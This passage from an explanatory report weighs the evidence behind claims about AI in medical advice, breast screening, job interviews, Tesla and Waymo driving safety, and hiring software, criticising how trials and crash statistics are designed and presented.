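People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who used one. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care, and about 43% of all answers on this were right.

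The comparison that other papers quote, 95% against less than 35%, probably makes the gap look wider than it is. An answer counted as correct if any condition listed was a match, so longer lists had a better chance, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The level of care allows a fairer comparison, because models and participants alike had to pick exactly one of five options. The models alone averaged 56%, at least 12 points better than the people using them, and for Llama 3 the difference was small enough to be chance. Because the models were wrong more than 40% of the time, someone who followed their advice exactly would often have chosen the wrong level of care.

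When the models had to rely on what participants told them, they mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time, a drop of 26 points. Participants' final answers included a relevant condition at least 34 points less often than that, so the larger loss came after the chatbot had already mentioned one. Chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 39% were correct, little better than if they had picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

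Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The chatbot told one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Tests without real users would not have predicted these failures. On 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, the models usually beat the 60% pass mark, and in several cases a model scored above 80% where the people using it scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but their performance on a given scenario was unrelated to that of real people. This is a problem for any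 developer that relies on simulated users to test a product.

The participants were not ill, and someone with real chest pain might take more care over the answers, or panic. Bean and colleagues preregistered the study, meaning they published their plan before collecting data, but they added the tests of the models alone afterwards. Half of the main comparison was therefore not in the plan, though giving a model the text of a scenario leaves little room for choices that would make the result look stronger. The age of the models is a bigger limitation, because the researchers collected their data between August and October 2024 and developers have since released much stronger models.

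### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* covers 960 responses to 60 cases written by clinicians. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. For diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, it recommended seeing someone within 24 to 48 hours. It handled classic emergencies such as strokes correctly. Its advice on borderline cases often changed, mostly towards less urgent care, when friends or relatives in the case played down the symptoms.

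No members of the public took part, so the errors were the product's alone. An OpenAI spokesperson told Advisory Board (2026) that the test did not reflect typical use, because people are meant to ask follow-up questions and give more context. That objection is fair for a test with ready-made cases, but the Oxford participants could send as many messages as they liked, and the correct answers still got lost. John Mafi, a doctor at UCLA Health, concluded that companies should run a controlled trial before releasing a product like this.

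A study of a Google chatbot came closer to ordinary use, because its 98 participants were real patients describing their own symptoms. They talked to the chatbot up to five days before an appointment at a Boston clinic, while doctors watched each conversation. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the doctors never had to stop a conversation on the safety grounds set beforehand, although they corrected or added to as many as six. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that the chatbot's suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases. The results are encouraging, but Google's parent company paid for the study, which took place at one hospital. It also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chatbot informed patients better than a search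 engine would have.

Expert users also have trouble spotting a model's mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors each answered 16 questions about skin conditions with help from a language model, without being told that some of its answers were wrong. The doctors became more accurate overall, but they also adopted some of the wrong answers. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but its users would still have to spot the rest.

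*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) gives a reason to expect the gap to persist. In a written case, someone has already turned a vague complaint into a list of medically relevant facts. Doctors normally do this by questioning the patient, and it matters a great deal. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history agreed with the final one in 66 cases. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) adds that training teaches a model to continue the text it is given rather than to notice what is missing. But both papers take the size of the gap from the Oxford study, so neither independently confirms it.

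None of these studies repeats the Oxford comparison by giving the same cases to a 2026 model alone and to people using it, so they don't show whether the gap has narrowed. The wider field is also short of evidence. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, included only four studies, all of tools that follow fixed rules instead of learning from data.

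### Breast screening in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish breast screening, but radiologists are in short supply. In the MASAI trial, software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas, according to Lund University. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this system or the usual double reading.

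*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main result, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, or within two years of the last round, after screening has found nothing. Their rate is a better test than the number of cancers found, because a programme can find more cancers by picking up slow tumours that would never have harmed anyone. The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported screening would pass if they could rule out an interval-cancer rate more than 20% above that of double reading.

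The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The plausible range for that ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI arrangement passed narrowly. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) described the result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers, which is too strong because the range also includes an 18% increase. Sensitivity is better evidence of an improvement, at 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so screening with AI found more cancers without raising the rate of false alarms, and radiologists had less reading to do.

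This strongly supports a fairly modest claim. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial did not test software working alone. It also does not directly show what would happen in countries where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, because there is no second reading for the software to replace. Public bodies and cancer charities paid for the trial.

### Job interviews led by AI

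In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested an AI voice agent that interviews job applicants by phone for PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that fills customer-service jobs in the Philippines. The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025 and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applicants to three groups. It assigned 40,103 to the AI and 13,557 to human recruiters, and let the rest choose between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, based on the interview and a standardised test.

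| Outcome | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| Still employed after a month | 5.42% | 4.62% |
| Share of starters who stayed a month | 82% | 82% |

For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about ten more offers, ten more people starting work and eight more still employed a month later. These figures cover everyone assigned to the AI, including applicants who refused to go on talking to a machine (about 5% of its interviews) and those for whom the system failed (7%). When Jabarian and Henkel asked the firm's recruiters to predict the results, 61% thought the AI's interviews would be worse and 48% thought fewer of its hires would stay.

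The last row of the table, calculated from the counts in the paper, shows that candidates who started work were equally likely to stay for 30 days whether or not the AI had interviewed them. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* repeats a common misreading, that they were 6% more likely to stay if the AI had interviewed them. The 6% applies to everyone who accepted an offer, including people who never turned up. An employer would still be pleased that the AI interviews led to more people starting work, particularly since *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), the revised version of the paper, found no fall in the productivity of those hired.

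The reason offers went up is less clear. The AI covered a median of nine topics per interview, against five for human recruiters, and Jabarian and Henkel think it drew out more useful information. But recruiters also scored the two groups under different conditions. They had met the applicants they interviewed themselves, whereas they scored AI interviews from a recording and transcript, knowing that a machine had asked the questions. They may have been more generous to applicants they had not met. An employer that adopts the same process would get the benefit either way, but the second explanation would weaken the claim that the AI is a better interviewer.

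The experiment is less conclusive about costs and fairness. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters needed about twice as long to review an AI interview. Applicants reported gender discrimination less often after AI interviews (3.3% against 6.0%). But only 14% of those invited to the survey completed it, and such a survey can't replace an audit of who gets hired. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* reports that, in a follow-up with the same firm, letting applicants choose their interviewer helped the firm and skilled applicants but disadvantaged less experienced ones.

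### How the four studies compare

| Study | Who ran it | Did they fix the outcome in advance? | How close was the test to the intended use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai eye clinics | Google, with Thailand's health ministry | No, they observed and interviewed | Very close: real patients, nurses and clinics |
| Oxford chatbot study | University researchers | Yes, but they added the model-only tests later | Partly: real people, but invented illnesses |
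| MASAI | Swedish-led researchers with public and charity money | Yes, one main outcome with a pass mark | Very close: routine screening |
| AI job interviews | University researchers, with a firm that uses the AI | Yes, nine outcomes with none ranked first | Very close: real applicants, but one firm and one kind of job |

Google itself published the problems found in Thailand, so a developer's involvement did not guarantee a flattering result. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* presented the work as an example of research that product teams need. The interview experiment deserves more caution because PSG supplied the data and decided how many applicants went to each group. Jabarian also took an unpaid post at PSG as Chief AI Economist in August 2025, after the experiment ended. He disclosed this in the paper, which states that the firm had no role in the analysis.

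Fixing outcomes in advance makes it harder for researchers to pick the most attractive result. MASAI was the strictest test because everyone knew beforehand which number would decide it. *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), the plan for the interview experiment, listed nine key outcomes but did not specify how long a new employee had to stay to count as retained. The one-month mark is the firm's own measure. Having nine outcomes makes a lucky result more likely, but this is a minor worry because the differences in offers, starts and retention would each arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

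How closely a test matches a product's intended use matters most when deciding whether a claim failed. Epic sold its sepsis model to predict sepsis, so a poor result counted directly against the company's claim. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ were general-purpose models. The Oxford study shows that their medical knowledge did not make them good medical advisers for the public, but it does not show that their makers had promised they would be. Bean and colleagues cite surveys in which one in six American adults consulted chatbots about health at least once a month, so the finding still matters.

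In both successful cases, the AI did a limited part of a job with an established routine, and a trained person made the final decision. The Oxford participants had to decide what to tell the chatbot and then judge its answer, without medical training for either task. This may explain much of the difference, but training does not guarantee good results. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI alone. In Thailand, Beede and colleagues found that the trained nurses who used the system varied in their own ability to assess the images. The interview result may not apply to other work. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) notes that it comes from one provider, one labour market and one family of jobs.

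### Rare harms and later versions

Even a good trial can miss a serious but rare problem. Doctors stopped none of the 98 conversations with Google's chatbot. If 3% of all such conversations were dangerous enough to stop, a sample of 98 would still include none about one time in 20. MASAI was far larger, with about 53,000 women in each group, but a harm affecting one woman in 100,000 would more likely than not have been absent from the AI group. If it had appeared once, the trial could not have shown whether the AI caused it.

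Trials also tend to include safeguards that ordinary use may lack. Doctors watched every chat in Boston, and specialists checked every image in the Thai accuracy study. A clinic that buys the software to save staff time has a strong reason to drop those checks. If it does, the trial results no longer apply to its patients.

The outcomes that matter most usually take longest to measure, and developers keep changing their products in the meantime. MASAI needed two years of follow-up to count interval cancers, so the screenings were three to five years old when the result appeared in January 2026. Jabarian and Henkel could report within months because they only had to wait to see who was still employed after one month. A hospital buying breast-screening software today may get a newer version than the one in the trial, and it needs evidence that the update has not made the software worse. A fresh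 test on stored mammograms can supply some of that evidence, but it won't show whether radiologists respond to the new version in the same way.

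## Crash records and safety claims for self-driving cars

Evidence on self-driving cars comes mostly from crash records rather than trials. A company divides its cars' crashes by the miles driven and compares the result with the rate for human drivers. Cars in ordinary use cover far more miles than any trial could, so their records can reveal harms too rare to show up in a trial. But drivers choose when to switch the software on, whereas MASAI randomly assigned women to a screening method. A low crash rate may therefore come from the software or from the kind of trip people use it for.

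### Which crashes and which miles count

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. A California ruling found an earlier version of that name misleading. The system steers, brakes, changes lanes and handles junctions while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. Tesla's statistics cover two kinds of crash. In a "major collision", an airbag or another single-use restraint goes off. In a "minor collision", no such restraint goes off, but the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds. The statistics exclude lighter contact, such as scraping a pole at walking pace.

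Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. Without such a rule, a company could leave out every crash in which the driver grabbed the wheel at the last moment. Philip Koopman (2025) argues in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that five seconds is too short, because a surprised driver can take longer to react. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) uses a 30-second window for the crashes companies must report. A longer window would probably add crashes to FSD's total, but outsiders can't tell how many, because NHTSA withholds the details of Tesla's reports at the company's request.

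### Tesla's headline figure

Tesla has told the public that drivers using FSD travel about 2.9 million miles per major collision, compared with about 505,000 miles for the average US driver. The first figure is 5.8 times the second. Both exclude highways, where all drivers crash less often per mile.

The FSD figure is a simple count and can be reproduced. Tesla's *Article 39*, which the company submitted as evidence for approval in Europe, lists 240 major collisions in 706 million non-highway miles in North America between January and October 2025, or one every 2.94 million miles. Tesla says it spent several months checking the data with the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, including whether FSD was on in each crash.

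Tesla estimated the 505,000 figure in several steps. It first calculated a national rate by dividing the miles that all US vehicles drive in a year by a federal estimate of the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow. Federal data do not separate highways from other roads in the way Tesla does, so the company worked out how crash rates differ between the two for manually driven Teslas and assumed the same pattern for the whole country.

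Some of these steps make Tesla look safer by comparison. The federal estimate includes every vehicle in a crash where at least one needed a tow, even if no airbags went off and the other vehicles drove away. A Tesla in such a crash would count only if its own airbags or restraints went off. The average vehicle on North American roads is also 12.6 years old, and many cars of that age lack automatic emergency braking. However, the federal figures omit crashes that nobody reports to the police, which makes Tesla look worse by comparison. NHTSA estimates that 32% of crashes with injuries and 60% of those with only property damage go unreported, though the share is probably smaller for crashes that need a tow truck. Tesla acknowledges that its assumptions may raise or lower the US average.

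Tesla later made larger claims. By November 2026 it was claiming nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, according to Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla. Chief executive Elon Musk and other Tesla executives have said that FSD is up to ten times safer. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* describes a Reuters investigation which found that the tenfold figure came from comparing Tesla crashes with airbag deployments against all US crashes, including minor bumps. Tesla's own description of its method, which mentions crashes that need a tow, implies a smaller mismatch, but in both versions the human total includes crashes that Tesla would leave out of its own total.

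Tesla's European submission does contain one result close to a tenfold difference. On arterial roads, which carry through traffic, older Teslas without modern safety features had 9.6 times as many major collisions per mile as Teslas using FSD. That is the least demanding comparison in the submission, on the type of road where FSD did best, and the older cars had only 23 such collisions.

After the Dutch authority approved FSD, a Tesla policy manager told Swedish officials that it could save 32,000 lives and prevent 1.9 million injuries. Carscoops explains that these figures use US data and assume that Teslas running FSD replace every vehicle on the road. The Swedish Transport Agency said it would "look behind headline figures" before deciding.

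### How the comparison group changes the result

The table shows how far each group drives per major collision, and how many times further Teslas using FSD drive. The US averages are Tesla's estimates, as Koopman quotes them, and the other figures are calculated from the counts in Tesla's European submission. "Active safety features" are aids that work while a person drives, such as automatic emergency braking and collision warnings.

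| Group | Miles per major collision, off the highway | FSD's advantage | Miles per major collision, highway | FSD's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average US driver | 505,000 | 5.8 times | 1.5 million | 5.7 times |
| Older Teslas without active safety features | 629,000 | 4.7 times | 1.56 million | 5.5 times |
| Teslas driven manually with active safety features | 1.33 million | 2.2 times | 4.70 million | 1.8 times |
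| Teslas using FSD | 2.94 million | | 8.49 million | |

Much of the headline advantage comes from the car rather than FSD. On highways, a manually driven Tesla with active safety features goes three times as far between major collisions as an older Tesla without them. For the owner of a new Tesla deciding whether to switch on FSD, the relevant comparison is in the third row, where the advantage is about twofold. Koopman made the same point using the highway figures Tesla published in November 2025. FSD's figure of 8.9 million miles was 5.9 times the US average but only 1.8 times the figure for Teslas with active safety features.

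Tesla's submission also gives figures for three types of road off the highway. Compared with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features, cars using FSD had 69% fewer major collisions per mile on arterial roads, 50% fewer on busy urban streets and 40% fewer on local roads. The collision counts also support the highway figure. Cars using FSD had 142 major collisions in 1,206 million miles, and manually driven ones had 2,430 in 11,409 million. This is 45% fewer per mile, an incidence rate ratio of 0.55 with a plausible range of 0.46 to 0.66, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

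Combining all types of road makes FSD look better relative to manual driving than it does on highways or other roads separately. Across all roads, cars using FSD went 5.0 million miles per major collision, 2.5 times as far as the 1.97 million for manually driven cars. The ratio was only 1.8 on highways and 2.2 on other roads. The combined ratio is higher because 63% of FSD miles were on highways, which are safer, compared with 46% of manual miles. If FSD kept its crash rate on each type of road but had the manual drivers' mix of roads, the ratio would be 1.9.

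The same thing seems to have happened with Tesla's public claims. In November 2025 the company advertised "7x fewer major collisions", although the ratio in its own figures was just under six both on and off highways.

### Road type and driver age

Road type explained most of the safety advantage in an earlier Tesla claim. From 2018, the company published quarterly crash rates for Autopilot, an older system that drivers used mainly on freeways, but not the crash counts or miles behind them. In *A Methodology for Normalizing Safety Statistics of Partially Automated Vehicles*, Noah Goodall (2021) calculated what the rates would be if everyone drove on the same mix of roads.

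In the first quarter of 2021, Teslas on Autopilot had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles and manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 48.8, about twice as many. But 93% of Autopilot miles were on freeways, against 30% of manual miles. In a large study that recorded ordinary Americans driving, crashes were 2.01 times as frequent per mile on other roads as on freeways. If Autopilot's freeway crash rate is *r*, then:

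0.93*r* + (0.07 × 2.01*r*) = 23.9, so *r* = 22.32

Goodall then applied that rate to the mix of roads in the large study, which was 28% freeway and 72% other roads:

(0.28 × 22.32) + (0.72 × 2.01 × 22.32) = 38.6

The same adjustment raises the manual rate from 48.8 to 49.5, and Autopilot's advantage falls from 2.0 times to 1.3 times. Over the 11 quarters Goodall examined, Autopilot's average crash rate was 43% lower than the manual rate before the adjustment and 10% lower after it. In two of those quarters, the adjusted Autopilot rate was higher than the manual rate.

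Goodall also adjusted for age. Tesla owners cluster between 50 and 70, and drivers of that age crash much less often than the youngest drivers. This adjustment raised the estimated Tesla crash rates by about 10%, which matters when comparing them with national rates. It helps less in comparing Autopilot with manual driving, because he didn't have separate age data for the people who used Autopilot most.

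These adjustments are rough. The share of miles on freeways came from a study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas and many of them driven around Boston, and the ages came from a survey of 424 owners. Goodall also had to assume that the difference between freeways and other roads was the same for Teslas as for other cars. Still, the adjustments showed that a single missing factor could account for most of a twofold advantage.

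In January 2023 Tesla revised its past crash figures in a way that made its comparison of Autopilot with manual driving less reliable. Goodall (2023), in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, found that the company had merged its two manual groups, cars with and without active safety features, into a single group "not using Autopilot technology". For the first quarter of 2021, the new group had 101.6 crashes per 100 million miles. That was almost the same as the old figure for cars without active safety features (102.2) and twice the old figure for cars with them. Autopilot's apparent advantage for that quarter rose from 2.0 times to 4.7.

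Goodall could not explain why the new group so closely resembled cars without active safety features, even though Teslas switch on automatic emergency braking at the start of every drive. An earlier study of cars brought in for servicing had also found that drivers left 93% of such systems on. Tesla said it had removed duplicate records and crashes in which no restraint deployed, but this did not account for the change. Tesla's more recent reports again list cars with active safety features as a separate group, and the European submission supplies the crash counts and miles by road type that Goodall lacked.

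### What the better comparison leaves out

Even within one type of road, drivers may use FSD on easier trips. In its submission, Tesla says its fleet comparisons do not control for traffic density, weather, road surface, time of day, lighting, or the complexity of the situation, such as merging in heavy traffic or driving through roadworks. It acknowledges that these could affect when drivers choose to use FSD, and describes its results as "observational associations" rather than proof of cause. Tesla is far less cautious on its public safety page, where it calls the improvement "clear and undeniable".

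Tesla's list leaves out other differences. It has no adjustment for who is driving, and owners who pay for FSD may be more or less careful than those who don't. The FSD group includes only cars with Tesla's newer Hardware 4 computer, but Tesla mentions no such limit for the manual group, so the FSD cars may be newer on average. Drivers also tend to take over when a situation looks difficult, and if they crash six seconds later, the crash counts against manual driving.

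Koopman raised many of these problems and concluded that Tesla's November 2025 report gave readers no useful information about FSD's safety. He also noted that Tesla publishes no death rate, and that the most violent crashes can destroy the equipment that would report them. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, show why the missing death rate matters, since the public knows of such deaths mainly through heavily redacted federal records.

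Some of Koopman's objections are weaker than others. Destroyed equipment would hide crashes in manually driven Teslas too, so it distorts a comparison with the US average more than a comparison within Tesla's fleet. He also doubted Tesla's figures because they show highways to be about three times safer than other roads, while federal death rates are higher in rural areas than in urban ones. But high-speed crashes kill more often, as Goodall points out, so a road can have few crashes per mile and still have many deaths.

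Tesla defends its claim by pointing to the comparison within its own fleet, which it calls the most direct and statistically valid because the same kinds of sensor record every crash. It says the US average merely reinforces the result. This is a good defence of a claim that FSD roughly halves major collisions, but not of a claim of a nine- or tenfold improvement, which depends on the US average.

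To cancel FSD's advantage altogether, hidden differences would have to make manual trips about 1.7 times as dangerous as FSD trips on local roads, 1.8 times on highways and 3.2 times on arterial roads. For comparison, differences in road type had inflated Autopilot's advantage by a factor of about 1.6. A hidden difference could therefore conceivably explain the result on local roads or highways, but one large enough to explain the result on arterial roads is much harder to believe. The evidence favours some real benefit from FSD with a driver watching, probably less than twofold. Koopman's verdict was fair for the public headline but would be too harsh for the submission.

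Europe may also differ from North America, and Tesla has little evidence from European roads. The company reports more than 793,000 miles across eight countries, driven by its own staff, without a major or minor collision "due to" FSD's performance. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features, crashing at their North American rate, would average only 1.6 major or minor collisions over that distance and would have none about one time in five.

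### Why supervised driving cannot show how the software would do alone

All these figures describe FSD together with a driver who can take over. Tesla itself tells European regulators that judging the system only by how well it drives would be a mistake, because its safety also depends on the driver stepping in and on the camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention.

Software of very different quality can produce the same crash record when drivers supervise it. Suppose the software would cause a major collision every 30,000 miles if nobody intervened, and drivers prevent 99% of those collisions. The cars would then have one every 3 million miles, close to FSD's figure off the highway. Software that would cause one every 1.5 million miles, with drivers who prevent only half, would have the same rate. Without drivers, the first system would have major collisions 50 times as often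 as the second. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know how often drivers take over and what would have happened if they hadn't.

The supervised record can't show that a car would be unsafe on its own either. Some crashes may happen because a driver wrongly overrides the software, and those wouldn't occur without a driver. Evidence about how safely a car drives itself has to come from unsupervised miles.

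### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in each car to monitor it. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026, or one every 57,000 miles. She compares this with Tesla's figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for the average driver, which makes the robotaxis' crash rate four times as high. Compared with another estimate of one crash every 500,000 miles, their rate is eight or nine times as high.

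This comparison has the same flaw as Tesla's headline, but here it makes the company look worse. Robotaxi operators must report even slight contact to NHTSA, and the 14 crashes include cars reversing into objects at 1 or 2 mph and a stationary Tesla in a collision with a bus. Most human drivers would never report such bumps, and Tesla's definition of a minor collision would leave many of them out, so the figures do not show that the robotaxis were four times as dangerous as human drivers.

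Tesla started removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. In July it told investors that its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The federal filings show three driverless crashes in May and three in June. Both statements can be true if Tesla does not count those crashes as notable.

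Motorhead found from the same filings that the driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles and had 24 crashes by the end of September, or about one every 83,000 miles. There were three crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September, but the fleet was also growing. At least one crash put someone in hospital. The cars with monitors had 19 crashes, two of them with injuries.

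Two million miles is too short a distance to show how the cars compare with human drivers on serious crashes. By Tesla's own figures, average US drivers would have about four major collisions over that distance off the highway, and manually driven Teslas with active safety features would have one or two. By chance, a robotaxi fleet as safe as those Teslas could easily have three, and one only as safe as average drivers could have two. This evidence is too weak to support the claim in the newsletter's title that the robotaxis have become less safe than humans.

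The total of 43 robotaxi crashes also includes five in which a remote operator was steering the car, although Tesla reported its automated system as engaged. Three of the five happened after the monitors started to leave. The software is not to blame for how the operator steered, but in four of the five cases the car needed an operator because it had stopped or could not proceed. Motorhead found no such crash in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, two rival robotaxi companies.

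A newer vehicle, the Cybercab, has even less of a record. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes, four of them in driverless cars and most of them at low speed. In one, another vehicle hit the Cybercab from behind, and in another, the Cybercab drove into a pothole at 5 mph. Nobody has published the Cybercab's mileage separately, so its crash rate cannot be calculated.

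It is also not always clear which miles belong with which crashes. On 2 December 2026 Tesla said its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not say whether this includes supervised driving or testing before the service opened. Dividing 10 million miles by the 24 driverless crashes would give one crash every 417,000 miles, five times better than the rate above, but the calculation would mix miles from one group of cars and period with crashes from another.

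### Waymo's record

Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google, has much stronger evidence. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). No one sits at the wheel during those miles, so the record measures how safely the cars drive themselves, which is what Waymo's claim is about. In February 2026, Gioino gave the reduction as 80% over 127 million miles, so the figure barely changed as the distance more than doubled.

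The size of Waymo's reduction depends on which crashes count. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) gives the company's figure for the worst crashes. Koopman quotes an earlier reduction of 79%, or 4.8 times fewer, for crashes in which an airbag goes off, the closest match to Tesla's major collisions. That multiple is a little below the one in Tesla's headline, but Waymo used what Koopman calls a much more nuanced human benchmark, and its cars had no driver to prevent crashes.

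Waymo publishes its methods, which gives outsiders more to check than they have with Tesla. According to Gioino's article, Tesla was the only company in the market that withheld all the details of its crashes from the public. Some details about its robotaxis have since become public, and Motorhead was able to quote from the accounts of their crashes in November. All such checks rely on companies reporting honestly, and Cruise, a former rival of Waymo, gave regulators a false report of a crash.

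An independent study found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, a 68% reduction, over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). This smaller reduction doesn't contradict the 82%, which covers only crashes with injuries. Waymo's rate in this study also can't be compared with Tesla's 12 driverless crashes per million miles, because Tesla's total includes every slight contact in the federal filings.

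Waymo's advantage varies by city. Archer (2026) reports in *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* that the gap between robotaxis and human drivers is widest in Phoenix. As with Epic's tools, the average may not hold in a given location.

Fatal crashes are so rare that even 270 million miles is a short distance for measuring how often they happen. Goodall cites a calculation that 100 cars would have to drive continuously for 12.5 years without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatal crash rate is no worse than the US average. At 25 mph, that is about 274 million miles. Waymo has only just driven that far, and Tesla's driverless cars had covered less than 1% of that distance by September.

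A low average crash rate can also hide a specific weakness. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets. The company says there were no injuries or collisions. If so, these drives slightly improve Waymo's published crash rate, because they add miles but no crashes.

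By the end of November Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of them for a problem it could not yet fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, November 2026). The recalls and the freeway ban do not invalidate the 82%, which measures how often people were hurt in the driving Waymo has done so far. But Waymo's cars run much the same software, so a fault that shows up in one car at a closed road can show up in every car that reaches it, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately. A rate based on past miles gives little warning of such a fault until the cars meet the conditions that trigger it.

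## Outside tests of hiring software

Employers don't learn how the applicants they turn down would have performed. By contrast, a hospital eventually learns which patients had sepsis, even those its software missed, and crash records include crashes by human drivers as well as by software. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) points out that a vendor building a tool from an employer's records can learn only from the people that employer hired. Results may therefore never contradict a claim that software finds better workers.

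Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs. The employer hires the 100 with the highest software scores, and 70 of them turn out to be good at the work. If 500 of the applicants would have been good, the software helped, because choosing at random would have produced about 50 good hires. If 800 would have been good, the software did harm, because choosing at random would have produced about 80. The employer sees 70 good hires in both cases. The cases differ only in the 900 rejected applicants, of whom 430 would have been good in the first case and 730 in the second.

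Comparing these hires with last year's helps only if similar people applied in both years. The employer could also check whether the higher-scoring hires do better than the lower-scoring ones, but all 100 scored near the top, so the comparison reveals little about people with low scores. Hiring some applicants at random would show whether the software picks better workers, but few employers would want to take on people their software rates badly. Jabarian and Henkel avoided part of the problem in their interview experiment by assigning applicants to interviewers at random. Most outsiders have no employer willing to do that, so they have tested other things, such as whether a tool scores the same person consistently or passes men and women at similar rates, though a tool can do both and still choose no better than a random draw.

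### What vendors disclosed in 2019

Raghavan and colleagues narrowed 322 recruitment companies down to 18 that sold predictive tests for screening applicants and had websites in English. The tests included questionnaires, recorded video interviews and games. In April 2019 the researchers followed every internal link on each website, downloaded reports and watched webinars.

Only five of the 18 vendors gave any information about validation, which checks that a test measures what it should and that its results relate to job performance. Two of the five only claimed to have done it. Koru gave some description of its validation, pymetrics offered a small case study, and Good&Co published several studies of its personality questionnaire, but not of the algorithm that recommended candidates for "culture fit". HireVue advertised "a highly valid, bias-mitigated assessment" but gave no validation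 information on its website.

Vendors said more about bias. Fifteen mentioned it, seven of them discussed legal compliance or unequal results between groups, and three of those named the four-fifths rule. Under this US rule of thumb, a selection method is suspect if one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. If 75% of men pass, for example, at least 60% of women should. Choosing candidates at random would normally satisfy the rule, because it favours no group.

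The law helps explain why vendors concentrated on pass rates. Federal guidelines require employers to validate a test only if it has unequal results. Raghavan and colleagues note that a vendor who evens out the pass rates therefore removes its customers' legal need for a rigorous validation study. Customers may still ask for one, but that becomes a business decision.

The review shows that vendors had published little evidence for their claims, which does not mean the claims were false. The researchers looked only at websites and did not ask for product demonstrations, so they could not see evidence that vendors shared privately. Pymetrics, for example, told its auditors that it gave technical documents to prospective clients under a confidentiality agreement. The findings are also more than seven years old.

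### Personality scores that changed with the file

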